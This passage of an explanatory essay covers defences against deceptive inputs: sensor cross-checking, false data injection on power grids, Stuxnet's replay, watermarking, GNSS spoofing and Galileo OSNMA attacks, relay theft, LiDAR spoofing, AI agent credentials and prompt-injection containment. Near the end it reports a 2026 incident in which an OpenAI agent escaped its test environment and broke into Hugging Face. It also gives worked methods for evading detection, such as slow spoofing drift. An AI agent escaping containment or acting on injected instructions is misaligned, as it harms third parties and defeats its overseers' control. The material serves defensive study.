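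The cart shows the same effect. The table gives the cart's limits, ignoring noise. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) notes that detection only requires the system to stay observable after losing as many sensors as the attacker controls, instead of twice as many.

| Sensors on the cart | What the system must know | False sensors it can detect | False sensors it can correct for |
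|---|---|---|---|
| 3 position | Position | 2 | 1 |
| 2 position, 5 speed | Position | 1 | 0 |
| 2 position, 5 speed | Speed only | 6 | 3 |
| 2 position, 5 speed, with a pull towards a mark | Position | 6 | 3 |

Protecting a few well-chosen sensors can do more than adding many exposed ones. One position sensor that no attacker can touch would be enough to determine the cart's whole state, even if all the others were false. In Al-Eryani's network, three counters inside the base station, out of the attacker's reach, raised the number of false channels the network could tolerate from two to six. The 2025 review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* describes an algorithm for choosing which sensors to protect.

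Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems reach the best possible limit, just under half of the sensors. "Almost all" means that if someone picked the numbers in A and C at random, the chance of getting a system like the cart would be zero. But engineers don't build machines at random, and many sensors don't respond at all to some parts of the state. A tiny error in the model can hide this. If the model wrongly gave speed sensors a response of one part in a million to position, the cart would pass the test on paper with three false sensors, though noise would swamp the signal. Al-Eryani found that a modelling error of a fraction of a percent could change the calculated limit by a factor of three. A measure of how strongly the state shows in the readings changed by only about 1%, so a published limit means little without that measure.

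Below the limit, a monitor can't always be right, but its designer can choose whether it errs toward false alarms or missed accidents. Al-Eryani constructs an attack in which a safe course of events and an unsafe one produce identical readings. The best monitor considers every state that fits the readings and acts if any of them is dangerous. If the track ends at 80 and the position sensors read 50 and 90, it stops the cart. This prevents the accident, but it also lets an attacker who controls one position sensor stop the cart at will.

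Working out which sensors are false can take a lot of computing. The most powerful method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. If 10 of 50 sensors are false, there are more than 10 billion possible sets, and no known method is fast in every case. Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimise the total size of the assumed errors instead of the number of false sensors. For the thermometers, this gives the median. Their method is fast, but it can fail where the exhaustive search would succeed, because a few sensors with large readings can outweigh many with small ones.

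*Sparsity in control problems* shows that more work is needed for systems that must react immediately. Many guarantees apply to an estimate of an earlier state, which the program reconstructs from a series of readings. The survey reports that two leading methods performed poorly when limited to the current reading, and it presents newer methods mainly for false offsets that stay constant.

All these methods also need a limit on the number of false sensors. The survey explains that more data can't replace this limit, because each new reading adds both an equation and an unknown, the amount by which that reading may be false. The limit has to come from knowledge of the attacker, for example that one person is unlikely to reach more than two of the sensors.

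### False readings that satisfy the equations

Operators of power grids estimate conditions across a network from many meters, and they have long had to deal with broken ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past the usual check. In the simplified model they study, the readings are

z = Hx + e

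where x is the state, H describes how the state determines each meter's reading, and e is ordinary meter error. The control centre computes the best-fitting state, x̂, using a matrix W that gives more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

It then computes the residual, the gap between the actual readings and those predicted from x̂, and raises an alarm if the residual's length ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ.

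Now let the attacker choose any false shift c in the state and add Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by exactly c, but the residual hasn't changed, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too.

For example, a network might have three meters that measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with true readings of 5, 3 and 2. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 7, the readings contradict each other, because 7 − 3 isn't 2. The best fit then differs from each reading by 0.67, which may set off the alarm. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 4, all three readings fit perfectly.

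Liu and colleagues found that on a standard test network with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needs to compromise only 10 to insert a chosen error into the estimate of one chosen part of the grid's state. That is less than 1% of the meters, far below the half that would defeat a majority vote. So few are enough because a local change in a grid affects few meters. Fawzi and colleagues proved a condition which implies that if some change shows on only 10 meters, no method that uses a single round of readings can always correct for more than four false ones.

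Liu and colleagues warn that the attacker must know the layout of the grid, which is hard to find out, and must alter the readings before the control centre uses them. The experiments were simulations, and the simplified model omits some of the behaviour of real alternating-current grids. But the lesson for cross-checking applies more widely. A consistency check shows that readings fit together, and forged readings will also fit together if the attacker used the same equations to make them.

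Tracking a system over time makes its sensor readings harder to forge. A Kalman filter, the standard program for this, predicts the next reading from its current estimate, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and corrects the estimate by part of the difference. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies an attacker who feeds false readings to such a filter while avoiding an alarm. The attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit only if the system has an unstable mode, a motion that grows unless corrected, like the tipping of a broom balanced on a fingertip, and the compromised sensors can hide that motion. In many other systems, physics limits how large the error can get before an alarm sounds.

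### Replayed readings and secret inputs

An attacker can also satisfy the equations without knowing them, by replaying readings the real system produced earlier. Bruno Sinopoli, presenting his work on such attacks at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* at the University of California, compared them to recording security video and playing it back during a break-in.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an early version of Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It infected the controllers of the system protecting the plant's centrifuges, which are fragile machines that spin uranium gas. The malware placed itself between the control program and the equipment, recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds, and replayed them in a loop during the attack. Meanwhile, it shut valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and the pressure rose.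 The control program kept running on the recorded values, so both the operators' screens and the automatic alarms indicated normal operation.

Stuxnet's other attack, in a later version, changed the speed of the centrifuges. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop. The malware suspended the control program during the attack, so the stored speed values stopped changing. Because normal speed is constant, the frozen values would have looked right. Popular accounts often say that this attack used the replay, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the malware. The attackers hadn't faked the sound of the centrifuges, and Langner thinks that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets.

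Nobody knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security reports in *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant?* that a major problem directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner points out that the number of infected controllers is unknown and that the 2009 problems could, in theory, have had another cause.

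Replay defeats a check against a physical model because the recorded readings fit the model. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014) explain in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* that a recording of a system in steady operation has the right statistics and can get past ordinary detectors. A check for exact repeats might catch a 21-second loop, but not a recording long enough to cover the whole attack.

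Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. A valve, for example, then opens slightly more or less than it otherwise would, which slightly changes the next genuine reading. A recording reflects an old signal, so it doesn't match the current one.

Suppose w is the random addition at one step and y is the part of the next reading that the model can't otherwise explain. If the system passes on a fraction b of the addition, then

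y = bw + noise

The detector multiplies each w by the y that follows it and averages the products. The average tends towards b times the average of w² for live readings and towards zero for a replay. If b is 1, the noise has a typical size of 1, and w has a typical size of 0.1, the detector must distinguish an average of 0.01 from 0, but individual products vary by about 0.1. Averaging 900 products reduces that variation to 0.0033, a third of the difference, and takes 15 minutes at one reading a second.

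Doubling the size of the random signal cuts the wait to 225 readings, or just under four minutes, but quadruples the power of the constant disturbance to the system. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem and gives a procedure that approaches the best signal even if the engineers don't know the system's parameters at the start.

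The method also works when there is only one sensor. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar consider a system with one input and one output, so there is no second sensor to compare readings with. The actuator, the device that carries out the command, adds a random signal that is hidden from the sensor. They show that the sensor then can't introduce any significant distortion without being detected. Detection alone doesn't recover the true readings.

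The test depends on keeping the random signal secret. Stuxnet's code received the commands that the control program issued, so it would also have received any random signal that program added. The attacker could then have added the plant's expected response to the recording, though this would have been harder than replay because calculating the response requires a model of the plant. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue for this kind of active test in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* because merely watching the data can fail against an attacker who knows the model and controls some of the channels.

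### Checking satellite positions against motion

Phones, aircraft and drones can check a satellite-navigation (GNSS) position against inertial sensors: gyroscopes, like the one in the hovering drone, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. From a known starting point, a program adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance travelled. False satellite signals don't affect this calculation. If a phone lies still on a table while its GNSS position moves 600 metres, the GNSS position and the calculated position disagree.

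*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to check GNSS against inertial estimates. One compares their averages over a chosen period. The other uses a Kalman filter and monitors the innovation, the difference between the incoming reading and the filter's prediction. A sudden jump in the readings produces a large innovation and triggers an alarm.

A slow drift may not, because the filter moves its estimate towards each new reading. Suppose it corrects by a fraction K of the innovation, and a spoofer moves the reported position of a stationary receiver by v metres at every step. The estimate starts to follow the false position and soon moves at the same rate. The correction per step, K times the innovation, must then equal v, so

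innovation = v / K

With K at 0.1, a drift of one metre per second produces an innovation that approaches but never exceeds 10 metres. If the alarm threshold is 10 metres, the estimate will be about 590 metres wrong after ten minutes, and no alarm will have sounded. A lower threshold would force the attacker to use a slower drift, but it would cause more false alarms. At one check per second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 86 false alarms a day.

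Comparing total movement over a minute would expose this drift, since GNSS reports 60 metres of travel and the inertial sensors report almost none. But inertial errors also grow with time. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high or too low gives a position that is wrong by

½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres

after a minute, and by 1,800 metres after ten. A spoofer who starts from the true position and accelerates the false track at 0.01 metres per second squared produces exactly the same disagreement as this small fault. The system can't tell which has happened. Many navigation filters also use GNSS to correct their accelerometers, so they may treat the spoofed drift as a sensor error and adjust the accelerometer to match it.

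Attackers have studied this weakness. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites a slowly varying spoofing algorithm designed to avoid such checks, and *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) describes a method intended to defeat them with an additional inertial sensor and feedback. Sensors can also drift slowly without an attack, and Bulusu notes that this may go unnoticed until a controller reaches its limits or begins to oscillate.

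Even so, the check forces a spoofer to start the false position near the true one and move it away gradually, whereas a false signal can make a receiver without inertial sensors report another city in a moment. Better sensors force the spoofer to move the position more slowly. An accelerometer with a hundredth of the error would reduce the position error after ten minutes from 1,800 metres to 18.

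## The case for authenticating the source

A spoofer who moves a false position slowly enough can pass every physical check, because those checks test only the content of a reading. Cryptographers assume that an attacker can imitate any content perfectly, so in their view a receiver should trust a message only if the sender proves they hold a secret that an imitator lacks.

### Secrets, challenges and signatures

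Remote car keys show why a secret code isn't enough. Early ones broadcast a fixed serial number, as Ross Anderson recounts in *Protocols*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. A thief trying ten codes a second would find a 16-bit number after about 33,000 tries on average, in under an hour. Manufacturers moved to 32 bits, which raised the average search to nearly seven years. But thieves could still use a "grabber", a device that recorded the code and replayed it after the owner had left.

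A recording is worthless if the right answer changes every time. In challenge and response, the car and the fob in the driver's pocket share a secret key, K. The car sends a random number N. The fob encrypts N together with its own name, T, and sends back the result. In the usual notation, where braces mean encryption with K:

car → fob: N

fob → car: T, {T, N}K

The car also has the key K, so it can decrypt the reply and check that it contains the number N. A reply recorded yesterday would fail because it contains yesterday's number. The check has to be strict, though. An early South African prepayment electricity meter tested only whether each code differed from the one before, so customers could buy two cheap codes and enter them alternately forever.

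Both sides of this exchange know K, so either could have produced the reply. That doesn't matter for a car and its fob, but if a broadcaster shared one key with a million receivers, any of them could forge its messages. A digital signature avoids this with a pair of keys. The sender calculates the signature from the message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures.

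Attackers can also get hold of keys. Anderson reports that between 2005 and 2015 researchers, thieves or both broke all the main remote-entry and engine-immobiliser systems. One used a 40-bit key that a computer could find by trying every value, and some Volkswagen models relied on one master key for millions of cars. Authentication therefore cannot lower φ, the chance of forgery, below the chance that an attacker has the key or can get its holder to use it.

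### Friend or foe

Air forces were probably the first to use challenge and response, in identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. In the Second World War, an aircraft that detected a friendly radar signal broadcast an identifying number. Later systems sent a random challenge with the radar signal, and only an aircraft with the right secret key could answer it.

A correct answer can still come from the wrong aircraft. Suppose a fighter challenges an enemy bomber with N. The bomber sends N to the fighter's wingman, whose equipment answers {N}K, and the bomber repeats that answer to the fighter. Designers can prevent this by requiring each aircraft to include its own name, B, in the reply, {B, N}K. The repeated answer then contains the wingman's name, so the fighter can tell that it didn't originate with the bomber.

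Names don't stop a relay over a longer distance. A South African air force officer told Anderson that in the late 1980s Cuban MiG fighters flew through South African air defences by passing the challenges to Angolan ground batteries. The batteries sent them to a South African bomber over Angola and returned its genuine replies to the MiGs. A former officer of South Africa's communications security agency disputed this, saying the equipment didn't yet use cryptography and crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Others told Anderson that similar tricks had mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. Even if the Angolan story is false, the method would work, because the reply would name a real friendly bomber that was somewhere else.

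Answering challenges also gives away an aircraft's position. In January 1944, decoded messages showed that the Germans were tracking British and American bombers at twice the normal radar range by sending challenges to the bombers' IFF sets. Some experts wanted to abandon IFF. Later systems authenticate the challenge as well as the reply. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a US military system that encrypts both.

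IFF can identify friends but not enemies. An airliner from a neutral country has no key, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter can't use the one it has, so a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

### What a valid proof establishes

Suppose a radar sends a number N and 20 milliseconds later receives {N}K, which is N encrypted with the key K. Light travels about 3,730 miles in that time, so somebody with K is within about 2,000 miles. Anderson stresses that this is all the operator knows. To conclude that friendly aircraft B is within 2,000 miles, the operator must also see B's name in the reply, assume that every copy of K is in secure and properly working equipment, and rule out their own equipment as the source of the reply.

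A valid proof can establish a message's origin and integrity, and also its freshness if the proof covers a fresh challenge. It does not establish that the message is true or what the signer meant. Anderson describes a fraud in which a pornography site asks visitors to prove their age by signing a random-looking number. The number is actually a coin dealer's payment request for gold coins the site has ordered in the visitor's name. The visitor's signature is genuine, but it approves a purchase they have never heard of. Using separate keys for separate purposes prevents this.

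How much authentication helps depends on where the forgeries enter. In the obstacle example, φ was 2%. Suppose 1.9 percentage points of this come from attackers on the car's internal network, and 0.1 from attackers who deceive the sensor itself. If signatures on the sensor's messages block the first group, the probability that a reported obstacle is real rises from 32% to 83%. If the shares are reversed, it rises only to 33%.

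### Signing messages from satellites

Satellite navigation signals are hard to authenticate because the satellites only broadcast, so a receiver can't send them a challenge. Their messages also have little room for signatures. According to berthub.eu's *Galileo's Proposed Authentication Algorithm*, Galileo, the European Union's system, had only about 40 spare bits per message, while even the smallest suitable signatures take hundreds.

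Galileo's solution is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite message comes with a short tag calculated with a secret key, which the satellites publish after the tag has arrived. Anyone can then use the key to check the tag, and only Galileo's operators could have made a correct one before the key was published.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, explain how receivers know that a published key is genuine. The operators start with a random secret key, K_N, and apply a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Repeating it produces a chain of keys:

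K_i = Hash(K_{i+1})

The last result is the root key, K₀, which the operators sign with an ordinary digital signature. The satellites then release the other keys in reverse order, starting with K₁. A receiver that gets K₅ can hash it five times and check that the result is K₀, but it can't work out K₆. With a new key every 30 seconds, checking one released a day after the root takes 2,880 hashes, or one if the receiver has already checked the previous key.

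The table follows one set of navigation data, such as a satellite's orbit and clock correction, received at noon. The satellites do all three things in every 30-second period, so a receiver authenticates new data continuously.

| Time | What the satellites send | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:30 | The navigation data | Stores the data |
| 12:00:30 to 12:01:00 | A 40-bit tag for those data | Stores the tag |
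| 12:01:00 to 12:01:30 | The key used to make the tag | Checks the key against the chain, recalculates the tag and compares it with the stored one |

A forger has about one chance in a trillion of guessing a 40-bit tag, but one who waits until 12:01:30 has the key and can make correct tags for any message dated 12:00. The receiver's only protection is knowing that the key is already public, so it needs a reliable clock. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) sets the basic time limit at 30 seconds. Receivers with less accurate clocks can use special tags whose keys come five minutes later than usual. If a clock isn't accurate enough even for those, the receiver must not use OSNMA.

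A receiver can't rely on the satellites to set its clock, because a recorded signal carries its own matching, out-of-date time. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) concludes that every receiver that uses TESLA needs an independent clock, set through a two-way exchange. If that clock runs too far behind, the protection fails without warning, and if it runs too far ahead, the receiver rejects genuine messages.

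OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have been required to have a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). GPS has no comparable civilian service in operation. *Galileo OSNMA*, a European Commission presentation by Fernandez-Hernandez (2025), lists authentication of GPS data among the improvements planned for after 2027.

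### Genuine signals, sent again

The service centre also acknowledges that OSNMA "does not prevent spoofing". A receiver works out its position from the satellites' messages and from how long each signal took to arrive, and OSNMA authenticates only the messages. A one-microsecond error in arrival time changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres.

The simplest way to exploit this is to capture real signals and rebroadcast them nearby, which the European Space Agency article *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* calls meaconing. The receiver then calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) describes a more flexible attack, in which the spoofer copies the genuine messages onto new signals with altered timing. The tags are real, so every check succeeds, but the receiver calculates its position from the altered timing. The European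 Union guidelines therefore warn that a position computed from authenticated messages alone "cannot be considered authenticated".

Wang and colleagues also attacked the receiver's clock. Their first target, a commercial Septentrio receiver, got its time from public internet servers without verifying where the answers came from. The receiver rejected replayed signals more than 30 seconds old. After the team forged the servers' answers to set its clock back, it accepted signals 150 seconds old. A U-blox receiver accepted a recording more than two days old.

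If a receiver's clock is set to a past time, the receiver treats keys that have since become public as if they were still secret. The team used old keys to tag forged navigation messages for a point in the Atlantic 1,000 metres above sea level. The U-blox receiver authenticated the messages and reported that position, with an altitude of 1,007 metres. The attack was reliable only within four metres of the transmitter, though stronger equipment would reach further. It also required control of both the receiver's clock and its radio signals, because the receiver checked the signal's time against its own clock. Getting the time from an authenticated source and refusing large backward jumps would block the attack.

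Galileo plans to counter altered timing with the Signal Authentication Service (SAS). A receiver measures arrival time by looking for a known pattern, the ranging code, in the signal. Civilian codes are public, so a spoofer can generate them. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, SAS encrypts the code on one of Galileo's signals. Receivers download parts of the encrypted code in advance, locked with OSNMA keys that the satellites haven't yet released. A receiver can record the signal, wait for the key, unlock the code and find when the signal arrived, without having to store a secret that a thief could extract.

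ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* reports that on 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions using the new signals from five satellites. The official validation is due in 2027. An attacker who captures and rebroadcasts the whole encrypted signal would still send the right code, but late. A receiver could detect the delay if its clock were accurate enough. It could also use several antennas to check whether signals that should come from different parts of the sky all come from one direction.

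### Measuring distance by time

Car thieves use relays too. Many newer cars unlock when the fob comes near, without anyone pressing a button. One thief holds a radio relay by the owner's front door while another stands by the car. The relay carries the car's challenge to the fob inside the house and the fob's genuine reply back to the car. Stronger encryption wouldn't help, because the thieves never break it.

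But nothing travels faster than light, so a relay can't shorten the round trip. Distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed in the 1990s to protect cash-machine users, uses this limit. The car measures the time t between sending a challenge and receiving the reply, subtracts the time δ that the fob needs to respond, and calculates the greatest possible distance to the fob:

d = c × (t − δ) / 2

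Here c is the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. The signal travels there and back, so each nanosecond of round-trip delay corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. A fob two metres away can answer in about 13 nanoseconds plus δ. If it is 20 metres away in the house, the reply takes at least 133 nanoseconds plus δ, however good the relay, and the car can refuse to open.

Making the processing time δ small and predictable is difficult. If the car allows more time than a device needs, a dishonest device can answer sooner and appear closer than it is. Answering 100 nanoseconds sooner would make it appear 15 metres closer. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) considers this kind of cheating. In *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, Rasmussen and Čapkun estimate that just converting a radio signal into bits and back takes about 170 nanoseconds, equivalent to more than 25 metres.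 Encryption would take even longer.

Rasmussen and Čapkun's protocol therefore keeps the slow cryptography out of the timed exchange. The device first picks a random string of bits and sends a signed commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the device from changing it later. The car, acting as verifier, then sends its own random bits. The device reflects each one back on one of two radio channels, chosen according to the next bit of its own string. It signs both strings only after this exchange. A relay that answers early has to guess, and it would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Because the hardware reflects the signal without decoding it, the prototype responded in under a nanosecond, so a cheat could appear at most 15 centimetres closer than it really was.

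Anderson calls ultra-wideband radio, which can measure the distance from fob to car to within 10 centimetres, the proper fix for relay theft. But *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) points out that distance-bounding protocols detect unexpected delays, not the relays themselves. They also show only that the fob is close, so a thief who has stolen it passes the check. And they need a device that replies, so they don't work for receivers that only listen to satellites.

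### Where there is no key

A LiDAR sensor does something similar to distance bounding when it sends a laser pulse and times the echo. Each nanosecond of delay again adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) points out that if an attacker records the pulse and sends it back, the false object can't appear closer than the attacker. However, older LiDARs fire in a fixed pattern, so an attacker who knows the pattern can send a false echo before the pulse arrives.

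Newer LiDARs vary their timing, and some also code their pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. Manufacturers introduced this coding, called pulse fingerprinting, to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another. They don't publish the details, but researchers think the code is the interval between two pulses. If so, an attacker who fires fast enough will match it by chance. Sato and colleagues used rapid firing to hide objects even from LiDARs with fingerprinting, both in the laboratory and on moving vehicles.

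A longer code would be harder to match, but eye safety limits how much laser power the sensor can emit. If four pulses share the energy of one and the sensor must detect each separately, each echo is a quarter as strong. Echoes from a large surface weaken with the square of the distance, so the sensor can detect such a surface only half as far away. Sato and colleagues therefore regard simple codes as inevitable.

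A camera sends nothing out, so it has no reply to check. Light from a real stop sign carries no more proof of its origin than light from a printed copy. A road authority could print a signed code on each sign, but a forger could photograph that too. Including the sign's location in the code would stop someone from using the copy elsewhere, but not from covering or removing the original.

Some cameras now sign each photograph as they take it. The signature can prove that a particular camera produced the file and that nobody has edited it since. But if someone points the camera at a sharp screen showing an invented scene, the photograph still gets a valid signature. Signing makes forgery harder, because the forger needs such a camera and a convincing staged scene instead of editing software.

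Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft through its counterpart, ADS-B. Neither system was designed with authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can fake a ship or a plane. Digital signatures would stop that, if registries in every country could issue and protect the keys. In *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, Kassas describes a problem that signatures would not solve. AIS broadcasts the position that a ship's own GPS receiver reports, so when someone spoofs the receiver, the ship sends a false position to every vessel nearby, and it would do so even if it signed its messages.

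### Credentials for AI agents

Authentication suits software agents better than cameras, because messages between programs are digital from the start. Yet many agents prove who they are as the old car keys did, with a fixed string that works for whoever holds it. *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, an article by ZITADEL, which sells identity software, cites a count of such secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The total for 2025 was 24,008, of which 2,117 still worked.

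A safer arrangement ties the string, usually called a token, to a private key that stays with the agent. The agent must then sign each request with that key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. ZITADEL also recommends tokens that expire when the task ends.

Agents also need a way to show whom they are acting for. Suppose Ana asks an agent to book a trip. If she gives it her password or token, the airline's server can't tell her from the agent, and its records will show that she did everything. The internet standard RFC 8693 calls this impersonation and defines an alternative, delegation. A delegation token names both Ana and the agent, and it can limit the agent to certain actions, such as booking flights but not changing her contact details. The server can then refuse anything else and record who did what.

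Standards for agents have begun to build on such tools. One older method lets a program register with a service under any name. In the November 2025 update to MCP, the preferred method is for the program to point to a description at a web address its owner controls. This ties the name to the address but doesn't prove which program is presenting it. The MCP specification warns that an impostor running on the user's computer can present a legitimate program's address. ZITADEL advises also requiring the program to prove it holds a private key, if it can keep one secret.

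By April 2026, more than 150 organisations supported Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange requests. An agent using it publishes a card listing the kinds of credentials it accepts. Whoever builds the system, not the protocol, decides which agents may request which actions. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to AI agents.

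Credentials don't fix two of the agents' weaknesses. An agent that follows an injected instruction uses its own valid token, so the server treats the request as authorised. A language model also can't check a signature by reading it. Ordinary software has to do that before the text reaches the model, because an email can contain the words "signature verified" without having been verified.

Credentials also identify only those who choose to present them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to trace it to OpenAI, so the source became clear only when the two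 companies connected their investigations.

Chocron and colleagues propose tracing such agents without their cooperation. An authorised investigator places a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. The company that hosts the agent's language model then searches its logs from that moment for the string to find the account. An evasive operator can rewrite incoming text to remove odd strings, so the researchers also use combinations of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. The method requires the hosting company's help and can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers.

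## The case for limiting what a false belief can cause

Training, cross-checking and authentication all miss some deceptions. Many security engineers therefore plan for the ones that succeed and try to ensure that a belief formed from untrusted input is never enough to cause serious harm.

Companies already limit the harm a deceived employee can cause. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will pretend that a refund never arrived or threaten harm if they don't get one, and sometimes the worker will give in. The company's software therefore limits how much a worker can refund. If the limit is $50, a customer whose lie is fully believed still gets no more than $50.

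### Why agents can't keep hostile input out

Boyd's fighter pilots tried to get through the observe, orient, decide, act loop faster than their opponents. They could mostly trust their observations because radar echoes obey the laws of physics and tampering with the equipment required physical access. In their essay for Schneier on Security, Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI agents lack this protection, since they have to read web pages and emails to be useful, and these can contain any claim. Acting faster doesn't help an agent whose opponent supplies its observations, and it leaves less time to check them.

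An agent also runs in a loop, and what it read earlier stays in its memory. Summarizing the conversation may carry an injected instruction forward, while clearing the memory also erases the useful parts. If each document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hijacking the agent, and a hijack lasts, then after 1,000 documents the agent has about a 10% chance of being under someone else's control.

In Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Raghavan and Schneier conclude that a system can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A system that reads widely and acts at once can't verify its inputs, and one that verifies everything is slow. The remaining choice is a fast, secure system with deliberately narrow abilities. At a drive-through restaurant, for example, they say an agent should handle food orders and pass everything else to a manager.

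Five thermometers can give the right temperature even when two of them are wrong, so the claim that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations goes too far. But an agent acting on a single email has no other source to check it against.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a simpler version of this problem in the 1970s. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident, with some details changed, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler wrote over the bills.

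The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but when it asked to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using. A list of forbidden file names would have needed updating with every new sensitive file, and it would have blocked people who had a right to write to those files.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

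An email assistant is a similar deputy, because it has its user's authority and reads text from strangers. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". Database engineers largely solved a related problem, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms. They made programs fix the command before inserting the user's text, so the database could never run that text as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts each token from all the text so far. Training can make a model resist prompt injections, but David C doubts it will ever rule them out.

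He therefore recommends assuming that an attacker can use any tool the agent can. One rule, which he takes from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. After opening a stranger's email, an assistant could do only what the stranger was allowed to do. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

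### Separating instructions from data

If the boundary can't go inside the model, ordinary software around the model can enforce it. The simplest way is to have the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can change the email's content.

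Many tasks can't follow a fixed plan, because the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design for such tasks. Its software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before an important action, the software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data led the model to choose it.

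On its own, this rule would stop an assistant from doing much after reading its first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the contents. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The main model fetches the emails, and the software stores them in a variable.
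2. The main model asks the second model whether there is a meeting request. The software permits only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The main model passes that variable to the calendar without ever seeing what is in it.

An attacker can turn a "no" into a "yes" or invent a meeting, but can't make the assistant forward the inbox, because a single yes-or-no answer can't contain that instruction.

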